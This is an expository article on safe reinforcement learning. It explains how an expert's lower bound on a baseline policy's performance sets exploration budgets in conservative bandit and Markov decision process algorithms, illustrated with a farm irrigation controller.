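# Safe reinforcement learning with an expert's lower bound on performance

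## What does an expert's lower bound on performance tell a learning agent?

Safe reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning concerned with systems that learn by trial and error and must avoid serious harm while learning. One approach starts from what people in the field already know. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that digital marketing, healthcare, finance and robotics commonly have an established way of acting that is reliable and satisfactory, though perhaps not the best possible. Someone who knows the domain can often say that this method achieves at least a certain score. Such a statement is an expert estimate, and an engineer can derive from it a performance floor, F, below which the learning system's performance must not fall.

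### Terms and a running example

The learning system, or agent, interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it observes a state, which is everything it has to take into account, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the step, and moves to a new state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

Suppose a farm runs an irrigation controller in episodes of 10 steps. At each step the controller reads the soil moisture and weather forecast (the state), sets how long the valve stays open (the action) and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for how well the soil then suits the crop. The total reward for an episode is therefore between 0 and 10. An agronomist who knows the farm says the current controller averages at least 6 per episode.

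The value of a policy is the expected total reward it collects from a given starting point, meaning the average over chance events such as the weather. The agronomist is therefore claiming that the present controller has a value of at least 6 from the start of an episode. Many authors make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor slightly below 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, notes that the discount can be dropped when the length of an episode is fixed and known, and a plain sum is enough for the farm.

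An environment model predicts the next state and reward for each action. *Model-based* agents learn such a model and use it to work out policies, while *model-free* agents learn policies without one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as the main division among methods. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines, in which the state never changes and the agent only has to find which action (or "arm") gives the most reward.

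### Why learning by trial costs something

Garcelon and colleagues describe exploration as a willingness to give up reward for knowledge. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a fictional company, Zonlex, that wants a learning algorithm to choose the contents of its landing page. Zonlex needs cash and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. Standard bandit algorithms can lose more than that because they experiment so heavily at the start, but an algorithm that never experiments will not find a better page.

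In their simulations, the default arm yields an average reward of 0.5 per round, one alternative yields 0.6, and three others yield 0.4. A learner that knows nothing about the alternatives and picks among them at random averages 0.45, which is worse than staying with the default. Because rewards are also noisy, the learner has to try inferior arms repeatedly before it can discard them. It could avoid these losses by always playing the default, but then it would never find the better arm. Prior knowledge, from records or a simulator, can shorten the period of loss, but trying an untested option still puts some reward at risk as long as that option might be worse than the known method.

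Regret measures the total reward lost by learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. Suppose the best possible irrigation policy averages 8 points per episode and the present controller averages 6. Keeping the controller for 100 episodes gives a regret of 200. An agent that averages 4 for 20 episodes and then finds the best policy has a regret of only 80, so exploring is better by this measure. But the farm collects 80 points over those first 20 episodes instead of the 120 it would have collected with the controller, and it may not survive long enough to benefit from the better policy. Because a good bound on regret still allows very poor early performance, people who care about that period also want a lower bound on performance.

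### Estimates, minimums, policies and bounds for each state

"An expert's lower bound" can mean an estimate of how well an existing policy performs, the minimum acceptable performance, a policy that the agent can run, or a lower bound on the value of each state. The literature does not always distinguish these meanings.

The agronomist's "at least 6" is an estimate of the controller's average, and it can be false. The years she remembers may have been wet ones, and the controller may really average 5. A floor, by contrast, is a requirement the farmer chooses by asking how poor a season the farm can stand, so no measurement could refute it. It can still be set too high. If the best possible policy averages 8, a floor of 9 is useless as an instruction because no policy can reach it.

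*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user choose any minimum level of performance. Its algorithm searches for a policy that it can show, from recorded data, to meet that minimum, and returns "No Solution Found" if it fails. This result could mean either that the minimum is unattainable or that there is too little data to confirm that a policy meets it. In the paper's experiments, the minimum is set to a measured estimate of the initial policy's performance. This is sensible if the aim is to persuade someone that deploying the algorithm will not make matters worse, but it uses the same number as both an estimate and a requirement. If the estimate is too high, the requirement may rule out the initial policy itself.

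A common way to turn an estimate of baseline performance into a floor is to set a conservatism level α, the fraction of that performance the agent may give up. Zonlex has α = 0.1. With the same α and an estimate of 6, the farm's floor is F = 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

An agent can respect this floor and still lose more than 10% of the present controller's performance. Suppose the controller averages 7. "At least 6" is then true, and an agent that averages 5.5 stays above the floor of 5.4, but the farm gets over a fifth less than before. A lower bound on the controller's performance is enough to set a fixed floor. Guaranteeing 90% of the controller's actual performance also requires an upper bound, because the level the agent must reach rises with that performance. Wu and colleagues use an upper confidence limit for this purpose in the version of their algorithm that has to learn the default arm's reward.

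A baseline policy is an existing way of acting that the agent can fall back on, such as the present controller's program. A mentor, meaning a trusted human or policy that can take over and choose actions during learning, serves a similar purpose. The algorithm in *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) takes as separate inputs a limit on the expected cost of an episode, a baseline policy, and that policy's known expected cost, which must be strictly below the limit. Safe reinforcement learning often sets a limit on costs instead of a floor on rewards. If each step costs 1 minus its reward, the farm's floor of 5.4 becomes a cost limit of 4.6, and a controller that averages 6 has a cost of 4.

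The distance between the two, here 0.6, is in the denominator of an upper bound on regret that Bura and colleagues prove. Raising the floor to 5.7 would halve the distance and double the bound, and a floor of exactly 6 would make the bound infinite. Besides setting the floor, the estimate therefore determines how much slack the agent has to learn with.

Lower bounds for each state let the agent judge what the present controller could earn if it took over partway through an episode. The agronomist's 6 is an average over whole episodes, and it applies only when the present controller runs from the usual starting conditions. Suppose an experimental policy runs for four steps, waters badly and leaves the soil parched. The agent then needs a bound for the present controller from that state, such as "from parched soil with six steps left, at least 2.5".

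*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm built on figures of this sort. SOOPER uses a conservative policy as its fallback and considers the fallback's worst possible result across the model set, which contains all environment models that the data and prior knowledge have not ruled out. Before each step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback. If the sum reaches the limit, SOOPER switches to the fallback. The expert need not write down a number for every state, because the algorithm computes these numbers from the fallback policy and the model set.

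Other bounds concern the best possible policy instead of a named one. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) starts with a guess at the optimal value of every action in every state. It compares each guess with one step's reward plus the guessed value of the next state, and uses the differences to derive upper and lower bounds on the true optimal values. *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (2024) stresses that the guess can be poor. Such bounds can speed up learning, but they protect the agent less than they appear to. Knowing that some policy could earn 2.5 from parched soil is of little use to an agent that does not know which policy it is. A complete table of such bounds can sometimes point to a suitable policy, but only if the agent already knows where each action leads.

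### A number needs a policy

If the agronomist says only that some controller averages 6, and nobody can produce that controller, the agent can infer that 6 is attainable but not how long to open the valve at the first step. Every setting it tries may be bad, and when its experiments go wrong, it has no method to return to while it recovers.

Bura and colleagues state that their problem requires knowing a safe policy, because the constraint must hold from the first episode. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that nobody can certify a policy as safe without prior knowledge of the environment. Their method requires a rough model, perhaps from a simulator, and a bound on the model's error, rather than a specific policy. It also assumes that at least one policy stays within the limit, with some margin, in every environment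 the bound allows. With this knowledge, an agent can in principle compute its own fallback policy. The expert can therefore supply either a safe policy or the information needed to derive one, but a performance score alone doesn't give the agent either.

Having a policy without a number is a much less serious problem. Wu and colleagues modify their algorithm so that it learns the default arm's average by playing it. The guarantee on regret keeps the same form, with one constant rising from 6 to 7, and in their simulations the loss from not knowing the average is fairly small. They prove the guarantee for bandits, where each play of the default is a fresh measurement of the same quantity. The farm could easily enough do something similar by running its present controller for some dozens of episodes and averaging the results. The agronomist's number saves that time, but only if the farm also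 has the controller.

But a baseline policy does not teach the agent everything it needs. Bura and colleagues note that running the baseline alone will not make the model accurate, because the baseline visits too few states and tries too few actions. If the present controller never waters at night, its data will not show what watering at night does. The agent has to depart from the baseline at some point, and the lower bound limits how and when it can do so.

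### What the promise covers

Niekum's lecture slides, *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, define safety as correctness plus confidence. A safe system meets or exceeds some measure of performance, with a guarantee, possibly probabilistic, that it does. F provides the measure, and the failure probability δ sets the confidence.

"With probability at least 1−δ" means that if δ = 0.05 and a thousand identical farms each ran the whole learning process, we would expect the guarantee to fail on at most fifty of them. The δ accounts only for bad luck in the data, not for a false estimate from the agronomist or any other false assumption in the proof.

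Guarantees differ in which policies they cover. The least demanding kind covers only the final policy. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), most theoretical results are of this kind, and guarantees during learning are much harder to get and usually require extra assumptions, such as a safe policy to start from. A farm with a final-policy guarantee of 5.4 could lose several crops before the guarantee took effect. Poor performance during learning is harmless if the agent learns in a simulator or from old records. Thomas and colleagues give a stronger guarantee, which covers each policy their algorithm proposes. They caution that "safe" in their sense describes what the data justify believing about a policy, so the policy may still be bad.

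A promise about the running total requires that, at every moment, the agent has earned at least a fraction 1−α of what the baseline would have earned by then. Wu and colleagues introduced this version for bandits, and Garcelon and colleagues extended it to problems with changing states. The obvious formulation, in terms of rewards actually received, turns out to be impossible to keep. Even the best policy can have an unlucky start. On the farm, a heatwave could bring the present controller's score down to 4 in the very first episode, already short of 5.4. Garcelon and colleagues therefore count the values of the policies that the agent runs instead of the scores they happen to get. For policies π₁ to πₖ in k episodes, with π_b as the baseline policy, the condition is

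V(π₁) + … + V(πₖ) ≥ (1−α) · k · V(π_b).

If V(π_b) is exactly 6 and α is 0.1, the right-hand side is 5.4k. Three episodes with the present controller followed by one with an experimental policy of value 4 give 22, against a required 21.6, so the experiment is allowed. The surplus available for such experiments is called the exploration budget, and it can grow large. After 100 episodes at 6, the agent could run eleven episodes in a row with a value of 0 and still meet the requirement, with 600 points against a required 599.4. Whether that is acceptable depends on the farm. A company that tracks cumulative revenue may accept it, but water from earlier years won't keep a crop alive.

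A per-episode promise requires every policy that the agent runs to have a value of at least F, however much the agent has saved up, so it forbids the experiment with value 4 in any episode. Bura et al., Vignola et al. and Wendl et al. all give guarantees of this type for expected cost. Wendl et al. reason that an agent may collect mediocre rewards while it learns but has to respect the safety limit in every episode. A per-episode promise implies the running-total promise for the same F, because the bounds for each episode add up, and it also covers the final policy.

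The expert's lower bound still concerns average performance. A policy that scores 10 in seventy episodes out of a hundred, and ruins the crop and scores 0 in the other thirty, has a value of 7, well above the bound. Only a guarantee about each individual episode excludes such a policy. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, contrast constraints on averages with constraints that must hold with probability 1, and observe that the stricter kind usually reduces reward. The algorithm in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) meets a particularly strict requirement, staying within a limit at every step of every episode with high probability. Such guarantees matter most where there are traps, which are situations from which the agent can never return to good performance.

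*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a suitable limit on expected cost can ensure that the agent stays inside a safe set for a whole run with a given probability, but that the two constraints are not equivalent. Suppose the field is waterlogged for all 10 steps in 4% of episodes and never otherwise. The probability of any waterlogging in an episode is 0.04, but the expected number of waterlogged steps is 0.4. Limiting the expected number to 0.05 would guarantee that the probability is at most 0.05, by an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use. However, that limit would also reject this policy, even though its probability of waterlogging is already below 0.05.

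The agronomist's figure is an average, so it guarantees little about any single episode. If scores range from 0 to 10, a controller can average 6 and still score below 5.4 in as many as 86 of every 100 episodes, provided the other 14 are perfect. A real controller is unlikely to behave this way, but an average of at least 6 does not rule it out. To get a lower bound on every episode, the farmer would have to ask her how bad the present controller's worst episodes get.

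## How does an agent earn room to explore?

An agent that must maintain a minimum average reward can make room for experiments by first exceeding that minimum. The arithmetic is simplest in a bandit problem, where every option has a fixed average reward and choices don't affect later rewards. The farm fits if the agent picks one complete watering program per episode and every episode starts from the same soil conditions. The present controller is then one option, worth 6 points on average, and the averages of the alternative programs are not yet known.

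The running-total promise of Wu and colleagues requires that, after every round t, the average rewards of the options picked so far add up to at least (1−α) · t · μ₀, where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward. The exploration budget is the surplus over this minimum, and it must never become negative. With μ₀ = 6 and α = 0.1, the minimum rises by F = 5.4 per episode, so each episode with the present controller adds 0.6 to the budget. An untried program might earn no reward, which would reduce the budget by 5.4, so the agent needs nine controller episodes to build up enough surplus for one trial.

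The figure of nine baseline rounds depends only on α. A baseline round earns αμ₀ more than the constraint requires, and a round with no reward falls (1−α)μ₀ short, so each trial needs (1−α)/α baseline rounds. That is 4 rounds for α = 0.2, 19 for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01. Fewer are needed if the expert can also give a lower bound on the average reward of the untested options. If the agronomist is sure that no program on the list averages less than 3, a trial falls at most 2.4 short, and four controller episodes make up for it.

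### Conservative UCB

The agent cannot compute the true budget, because it doesn't know the averages of the alternatives. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses confidence intervals instead. It builds on UCB ("upper confidence bound"), a standard bandit method that always picks the option whose average could plausibly be the highest. In each round, Conservative UCB takes four steps:

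1. It computes an interval around the observed mean of each alternative. The interval narrows as trials accumulate, and its lower end never goes below zero. An untried option has a lower bound of zero.
2. It proposes the option with the highest upper bound.
3. It estimates the budget pessimistically. It adds up the lower bounds of all the options it has played so far, adds the lower bound of the proposed option, and subtracts (1−α) · t · μ₀. Baseline rounds count at their known value, μ₀.
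4. If the result is zero or more, it plays the proposed option. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

An option can have a high upper bound because it is good or because the agent has hardly tested it, and both are reasons to try it. The lower bounds provide the safety because, with probability at least 1−δ, every interval contains the true average in every round, and the true budget is then at least as large as the estimate.

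On the farm, the estimate rules out experiments for nine episodes. In the tenth, it comes to 54 + 0 − 54 = 0, and the agent runs a new program. Suppose the program scores 7. One noisy score is weak evidence, so the lower bound stays at zero and the agent must run the controller for another nine episodes before the next trial. As scores accumulate, the bound rises and each trial requires fewer controller episodes beforehand. Once the bound passes 5.4, running the program adds to the budget.

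Step 3 also applies the latest lower bound to earlier trials. If the program's lower bound reaches 7 after 30 trials, all 30 count as 7 points each and contribute 30 × 1.6 = 48 to the budget, even though the agent counted the early ones as worth nothing when it ran them. But the lower bound can take a long time to rise. With four alternatives and δ = 0.05, the simplest interval that Wu and colleagues give still extends 0.6 either side of the mean after 100 trials, on a scale where averages lie between 0 and 1. They also give a more complicated formula that works better in practice.

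### Saving first or saving as needed

A more obvious strategy, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to build the whole budget at the start. The agent plays the baseline until its budget covers the largest regret that an ordinary bandit algorithm could incur over the planned period, then runs that algorithm without restrictions. If this worst-case regret is 300 points, the farm has to run the present controller for 300 / 0.6 = 500 episodes first. If the best program averages 8, those 500 episodes alone cause a regret of 1,000. The agent also has to know in advance how long it will operate, because the worst-case regret depends on the length of the period.

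The table below compares the regret bounds for K alternatives and n rounds. L grows only logarithmically with n, and the first row omits logarithmic factors.

| Strategy | Order of the worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| Ordinary UCB, no floor | √(Kn) |
| BudgetFirst | √(Kn) / (αμ₀), up to a logarithmic factor |
| Conservative UCB | √(KnL) + KL / (αμ₀) |
| Lower bound for any algorithm that meets the floor | the larger of √(Kn) and K / (αμ₀) |

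With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the factor 1/(αμ₀) is 20. In BudgetFirst's regret bound, this factor multiplies a term that grows tenfold when the run becomes a hundred times longer. In Conservative UCB's bound, it multiplies a term that hardly grows, so over a long run the safety constraint adds little regret compared with the regret from ordinary learning.

The proof shows why the penalty is only an added term in the regret. UCB stops proposing an inferior option once it has enough evidence against it, and the number of trials this takes grows only logarithmically with time. Inferior options can therefore drain only a limited amount from the budget, and because each baseline round puts αμ₀ back, a limited number of baseline rounds is enough. Each of those rounds loses the difference in mean reward between the best option and the baseline, which is small if the baseline is already good. Even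 a very small α can then add little regret, provided that most of the alternatives are clearly bad and the agent can discard them quickly.

The lower bound means no algorithm can do substantially better for every possible set of averages. It applies even to algorithms that meet the requirement only in the last round, so an algorithm that meets it in every round need do no worse in the worst case, apart from the logarithmic factor.

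Wu and colleagues simulated problems with five options, averaging about 4,000 runs for each data point. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually performed nearly as well as unconstrained UCB. Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm that meets the requirement only at the end, had very low regret because it could explore early, but it broke the requirement in the early rounds. These small artificial problems were meant to check the theory, and they give little evidence of how long the saving phase would last on a real website.

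Conservative UCB is also stricter than necessary. When it rejects a proposal, it always plays the baseline, even if another alternative is known to be safe and would give it more information. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) lets the agent play such alternatives. Wu and colleagues had considered a similar change, which plays the option with the highest lower bound, and concluded that it is preferable in practice but improves the regret by at most a constant factor.

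### Options that share features

Conservative UCB learns about each option separately, which is slow when there are many. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) covers problems in which each option has a list of features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for all options. On the farm, the features might be the amount of water, the share of it delivered at night and the forecast temperature. When the agent tries one program, it therefore also learns something about similar programs.

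The CLUCB algorithm keeps a set of weightings that the data have not ruled out. It proposes the option that looks best under the most favourable weighting in the set, then checks whether the floor would still be met under the least favourable one. The check applies the same weighting to all the experiments, past and proposed. This is less pessimistic than assuming the worst about each experiment separately, because there may be no single weighting that makes them all bad.

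Kazerouni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed δ, the extra regret from meeting the floor does not grow with time. After m exploratory rounds, the losses from exploring grow roughly like √m, while the losses the floor allows grow in proportion to m. The allowed losses eventually stay larger than the losses from exploring, and from then on the algorithm never needs the baseline. In simulations with 100 options, four features and the tenth-best option as the baseline, CLUCB began by following the baseline and later approached the regret of the unconstrained version. It met the floor throughout the first 1,000 rounds for every α they tried. The unconstrained version fell below the floor in a significant number of those rounds, especially when α was small.

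Features also let an agent explore without first accumulating surplus reward. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) requires every round to earn at least a fraction 1−α of the baseline's reward. The agent starts by adding small random changes to the baseline action, and the paper derives how large they can be while staying within the shortfall allowed in each round.

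### When the baseline's value is uncertain

If the agent has to estimate μ₀ as well, it must allow for its experiments performing badly and the baseline performing well. Wu and colleagues reduce this pessimism by subtracting the baseline rounds already run from the requirement. Suppose the agent is choosing a program for episode 100 and ran the baseline controller in 80 of the previous 99. With α = 0.1, its total reward must at least match that of 90 controller episodes. The 80 it has run count for 80 of these, however well the controller performs. The 20 experiments, including the proposed one, must make up the other 10, so the agent applies the controller's upper bound only to those 10. Kazerouni and colleagues also have a version of CLUCB for unknown baselines, whose regret grows at the same rate but with a larger constant.

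*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) identifies another source of waste. Suppose a proposed program is identical to the present controller, and the data put their common average between 5 and 7. Comparing the program's lowest value with the controller's highest gives 5 − 0.9 × 7 = −1.3, so the agent would deduct 1.3 from its budget for doing exactly what the controller does. But the program exceeds the requirement by a tenth of the common average, which is at least 0.5. The two results differ by 1.8 because the first calculation uses both 5 and 7 for the same unknown number.

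Cheng's algorithm, Reserve-C4B, avoids this by putting a lower bound directly on the difference between the option's reward and 1−α times the baseline's, using the same weights for both. An extension, prefix refresh, re-estimates the total of all past choices whenever new data arrive and keeps the previous estimate if it is higher. Cheng tested both in simulations with 200 rounds, 32 candidates per round and α = 0.05. Before each run, the agent received 20 past observations, either of varied options or of the baseline alone. The table gives the share of rounds in which the agent fell back on the baseline.

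| Method | Varied past data | Baseline data only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Bound on the difference | 19.4% | 91.8% |
| Bound on the difference, with refresh | 0.5% | 12.1% |

Bounding the difference helps little when all the past data come from the baseline, because such data contain almost no information about features that the baseline never varies. Without the refresh, the pessimistic early estimates are also never revised. With baseline data only, an unconstrained algorithm fell below the performance floor in 16.4% of runs, while the constrained algorithms never did in any setting. The simulations satisfy the assumptions of the proof, including linear rewards and a known noise level, so they show how much the method reduces caution, but not how well it would work on a real farm.

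### Counting the rewards actually received

The guarantees so far concern averages, and they can fail with probability δ. A start-up with debts to pay may need a guarantee on the money it actually receives. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) requires the rewards received by every time t to total at least (1−α)μ₀t, with certainty. Because an unlucky start with a random baseline could break this requirement, the paper assumes that the baseline gives a fixed, known reward, as a bank deposit does. Du and colleagues note that a small change to the algorithm also allows a baseline whose reward varies within a known interval.

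Their algorithm, GenCB, needs no confidence intervals for its safety check. It experiments only if its total reward would still meet the requirement if the next episode scored zero. Suppose the present controller always scored exactly 6. After nine episodes the agent has 54 points, enough for a trial. If the trial scores 7, the total is 61. The requirement for the next episode is 59.4, so the agent can experiment again immediately, whereas Conservative UCB would have had to run the controller for another nine episodes. If the trial scores 2 instead, the agent must run the controller for six episodes before the next trial.

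GenCB can add this check to any standard bandit algorithm with suitable regret bounds, and Du and colleagues prove that the additional expected regret does not grow with time. In their experiments, which include problems with 24 to 144 alternatives, GenCB used the baseline less than Conservative UCB did and had significantly lower regret. The basic version does not apply to the irrigation controller, because the controller's scores depend on the weather.

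### Capping the total loss

When the floor is a fraction of the baseline's performance, the total permitted loss keeps growing. On the farm, it grows by 60 points every 100 episodes. An alternative is to cap the total loss.

Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, let an agent earn room to explore when it knows the baseline's average reward, μ₀, but can never run the baseline. Because the agent cannot build up a budget by running the baseline first, it needs a budget B at the start. Each trial changes the budget by the reward received minus μ₀, so on average options worse than the baseline shrink it and better ones increase it. The goal is also different, since the agent has to identify the best option within a limited number of trials.

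SHPRR tries all the remaining options equally often, discards the worse half and repeats. Trials in the early phases use the most budget on average because the bad options are still present, so SHPRR gives these phases a larger share. Each phase's share is proportional to the number of remaining options raised to a power between 0 and 1. If there are eight options at the start, the phases have 8, 4 and 2 options. A power of 0 gives each phase a third of the budget, and a power of 1 gives them 57%, 29% and 14%. A phase stops once its remaining budget might not cover the worst possible trial, so the agent never exceeds the cap.

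In an artificial problem called Trap, SHPRR with a power of 0.9 found the best option in 93% of 500 runs, against 52.8% for a similar method that divides the budget equally. In another artificial problem, with one outstanding option and otherwise uniform costs, a competing method reached 99.8% and SHPRR about 90%. On three sets of ratings from the *New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest and one set of advertising data, a power of 0.5 gave the best result on three of the four datasets. A higher power did worse on two of the caption contests because it left too little budget to tell the last few candidates apart.

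*Prudent-Banker* (2026) and *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) both cite a result showing that an agent that can run the baseline cannot always keep its total loss below a constant and still approach the performance of the best option. If the agent sees only the reward of the option it plays, and the baseline always plays the same option, a constant cap on loss generally implies that regret against other options grows in proportion to time in the worst case. Roughly, the cap allows too few trials to find out whether a neglected option has become good. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* avoids the problem by assuming that the agent sees the rewards of all the options in every round. *Prudent-Banker* assumes a baseline that chooses at random and gives every option some chance, so running it also provides information about the alternatives.

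*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) weakens this requirement when a choice consists of several parts, such as a route made up of road segments, and the agent observes the loss on each part it uses. The baseline then has to use every segment at least sometimes, but not every route. In each round, the paper's algorithm, DUET, follows either a learning algorithm or the baseline, at first with equal probability. It raises the learner's probability once the learner's estimated losses are clearly lower than the baseline's, and restarts with a lower probability for the learner if the learner's regret exceeds an allowance.

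DUET's expected loss relative to the baseline grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, even if an adversary sets the losses. For routes of two segments, with losses of up to 1 per segment and a baseline that uses each segment at least half the time, the bound is 60 after 1,000 rounds and 100 after a million. The bound applies to the expected loss at any time fixed in advance, so a particular run can do worse. The current irrigation controller would not meet the condition on the baseline if it never waters at night.

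### Learning from preferences

People often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to score either one, and developers use such comparisons to fine-tune language models. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies an agent that shows a user two items in each round and learns only which one the user prefers. An item's score is its probability of beating the best item available, so the highest possible score is ½. After every round, the scores of the better item from each pair so far must add up to at least 1−α times the baseline's total.

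CLUCB's safety check does not work reliably in this setting. The agent can learn from comparisons how much better one item is than another, but not how good either is in absolute terms, so a lower bound on absolute quality can stay loose however many comparisons it collects. Deb and colleagues construct a case in which the unchanged check leads to regret that grows in proportion to time, even though the agent knows the baseline's quality exactly. Their algorithms instead estimate how far the proposed items fall short of the best one, which depends only on differences in quality.

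Falling back on the baseline is also harder, because showing the baseline item next to itself produces a random choice that teaches the agent nothing. Deb and colleagues instead pair the baseline with the most informative of the promising items. This is safe because only the better item in the pair counts towards the floor, although the user may still see one poor item.

With α = 0.05 and a baseline score of 0.4, each fallback adds 0.02 to the budget. Showing a pair that might fall short of the best item by 1 unit of utility uses up to 0.13 of the budget, and seven fallbacks add enough to cover that. If the possible shortfall is below 0.48, showing the pair adds to the budget.

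Deb and colleagues report a safety ratio, which is the agent's total score divided by the baseline's. They ran 50 simulations of 10,000 rounds in each setting:

- With linear utilities and α = 0.05, the ratio had to stay above 0.95. The unconstrained algorithm's average ratio fell to 0.839 and stayed below the floor for roughly the first 100 rounds. The conservative version never fell below 0.991, and its regret was 1.39 times as high. Always choosing the baseline item led to 3.5 times the regret of the conservative version.
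- With more general utilities and α = 0.02, the unconstrained algorithm's average ratio started at 0.862 and stayed below the floor for about 190 rounds. The conservative version stayed at or above 1.014, with 2.69 times the regret.

These ratios are averages over the 50 simulations, so individual runs may have dipped lower. Deb and colleagues also tuned the algorithms to be less cautious than the proofs require. In the linear case, they shrank the confidence radius to a twentieth of its theoretical size, so the proof does not cover the version they tested. In the general case, the extra regret arose mainly where the floor was tight. With α at 0.05 or more, or with only 10 items to choose from, the conservative version matched or beat the unconstrained one.

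## What changes when actions alter the agent's future situation?

A bandit agent faces the same situation in every round, so each round of playing the baseline adds a known amount to the exploration budget. When actions change the state, an action can yield a good reward now but leave the agent in a state where even the baseline does badly. This makes it harder to extend strategies like Conservative UCB from bandits to reinforcement learning in general, as Wu and colleagues expected would be possible.

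Suppose the irrigation controller runs all year without resetting every 10 steps. In normal soil it averages 0.6 per step, and with α = 0.1 the required total rises by 0.54 per step. After ten steps the agent has a surplus of 0.6, and it tries keeping the valve shut for one step. The soil is still moist, so the step earns 0.6 and would pass a check on immediate reward. By the next step the soil is dry. The baseline controller takes over again, but it earns only 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 over the four steps it needs to restore the field. The agent now has 8.0 points against a required 8.1, so it has broken the requirement while running the baseline.

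### Four ways to state the requirement

Garcelon and colleagues compare four versions of the running-total promise for this setting. One version credits each policy with its gain, which is its long-run average reward per step. But the gain describes only what a policy earns once conditions have settled. A new watering policy might average 0.7 in the long run but only 0.3 during its first 50 steps, while the soil adjusts. An agent that switches to another such policy every 50 steps would be credited with 0.7 per step but earn only 0.3.

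Counting the rewards received would expose this, but even the best policy can then fail through bad luck, as in the heatwave example. The requirement could allow for luck, but the allowance would have to grow in proportion to √t. If luck typically shifts the total by 2 points over 100 steps, the typical shift over 10,000 steps is about 20 points.

Another version compares the baseline's expected total with the learning algorithm's expected total, averaged over every run the algorithm might have had. That includes runs in which different early data would have led it to choose different policies. This version accounts properly for delayed effects, but the agent has only one run from which to estimate the average. It could learn a model and simulate its own learning process many times in that model, but the computation would be prohibitive, and the error in the estimated total would grow with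 time.

Garcelon and colleagues therefore treat the policies that the agent has actually run as fixed, and ask what that sequence would earn on average from the starting state:

E[reward over t steps | π₁, …, πₜ] ≥ (1−α) · E[reward over t steps | π_b].

Here πᵢ is the policy in use at step i. The condition includes delayed effects but leaves out luck in the rewards. The agent can check it with a learned model. Luck still affects which policies the agent chooses, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. If the environment restarts from the same state after a fixed number of steps, this becomes the earlier condition on the sum of the policies' values, and the problem is again much like a bandit problem, with whole policies as the options.

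### Checking a policy before running it

For environments that never restart, Garcelon and colleagues propose CUCRL2, which adds a safety check to an established learning algorithm called UCRL2. CUCRL2 divides time into stretches and keeps to one policy throughout each. (The paper calls these stretches episodes.) Before each stretch, it takes four steps:

1. It updates its model set with all the data so far, including data from the baseline.
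2. It finds the policy with the highest gain in any model of the set. This is UCRL2's proposal.
3. It computes the lowest gain that the proposed policy has in any model of the set.
4. It adds up pessimistic totals for the past stretches and the proposed one. If the sum is at least 1−α times the most that the baseline could have expected to earn, it runs the proposed policy. Otherwise it runs the baseline.

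The pessimistic total for a stretch is its length times the policy's gain, minus an allowance for starting in a bad state. The allowance is the difference in expected total reward between starting in the best state and starting in the worst. When the soil starts dry, the irrigation controller loses 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1 point before the soil is back to normal, so its allowance is 1 if dry soil is the worst state.

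After five stretches of 100 steps each with the controller, the agent can count on 5 × (60 − 1) = 295 points. It considers a policy whose lowest gain is 0.3 and whose allowance is 2. UCRL2 normally ends a stretch at a moment it cannot predict, so CUCRL2 limits each stretch to at most one step longer than the last. The new policy could therefore run for 101 steps, which would add 30.3 − 2 = 28.3 points and bring the total to 323.3. Over all 601 steps, the controller could have expected at most 360.6 + 1 = 361.6 points, and 90% of that is 325.4. Because 323.3 is below this threshold, the agent rejects the policy and runs the controller for another 100 steps. The total with the new policy would then be 382.3, above the new threshold of 379.4, so the policy may run.

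CUCRL2 assumes that the baseline's gain and allowance are both known. Garcelon and colleagues consider this reasonable because a company has historical data on the policy it already uses. Such data should give a good estimate of the gain, but perhaps not of the allowance, since a competent controller's records contain few dry fields. To estimate the allowance, the agronomist would have to know how the controller performs in conditions that rarely occur under its control. CUCRL2 can estimate both quantities as it learns, but Garcelon and colleagues call their method for doing so very pessimistic.

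Regret after T steps provably grows roughly in proportion to √T, as it does for UCRL2. The number of steps spent on the baseline can also grow like √T, whereas in bandits it hardly grows. With fixed-length episodes, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

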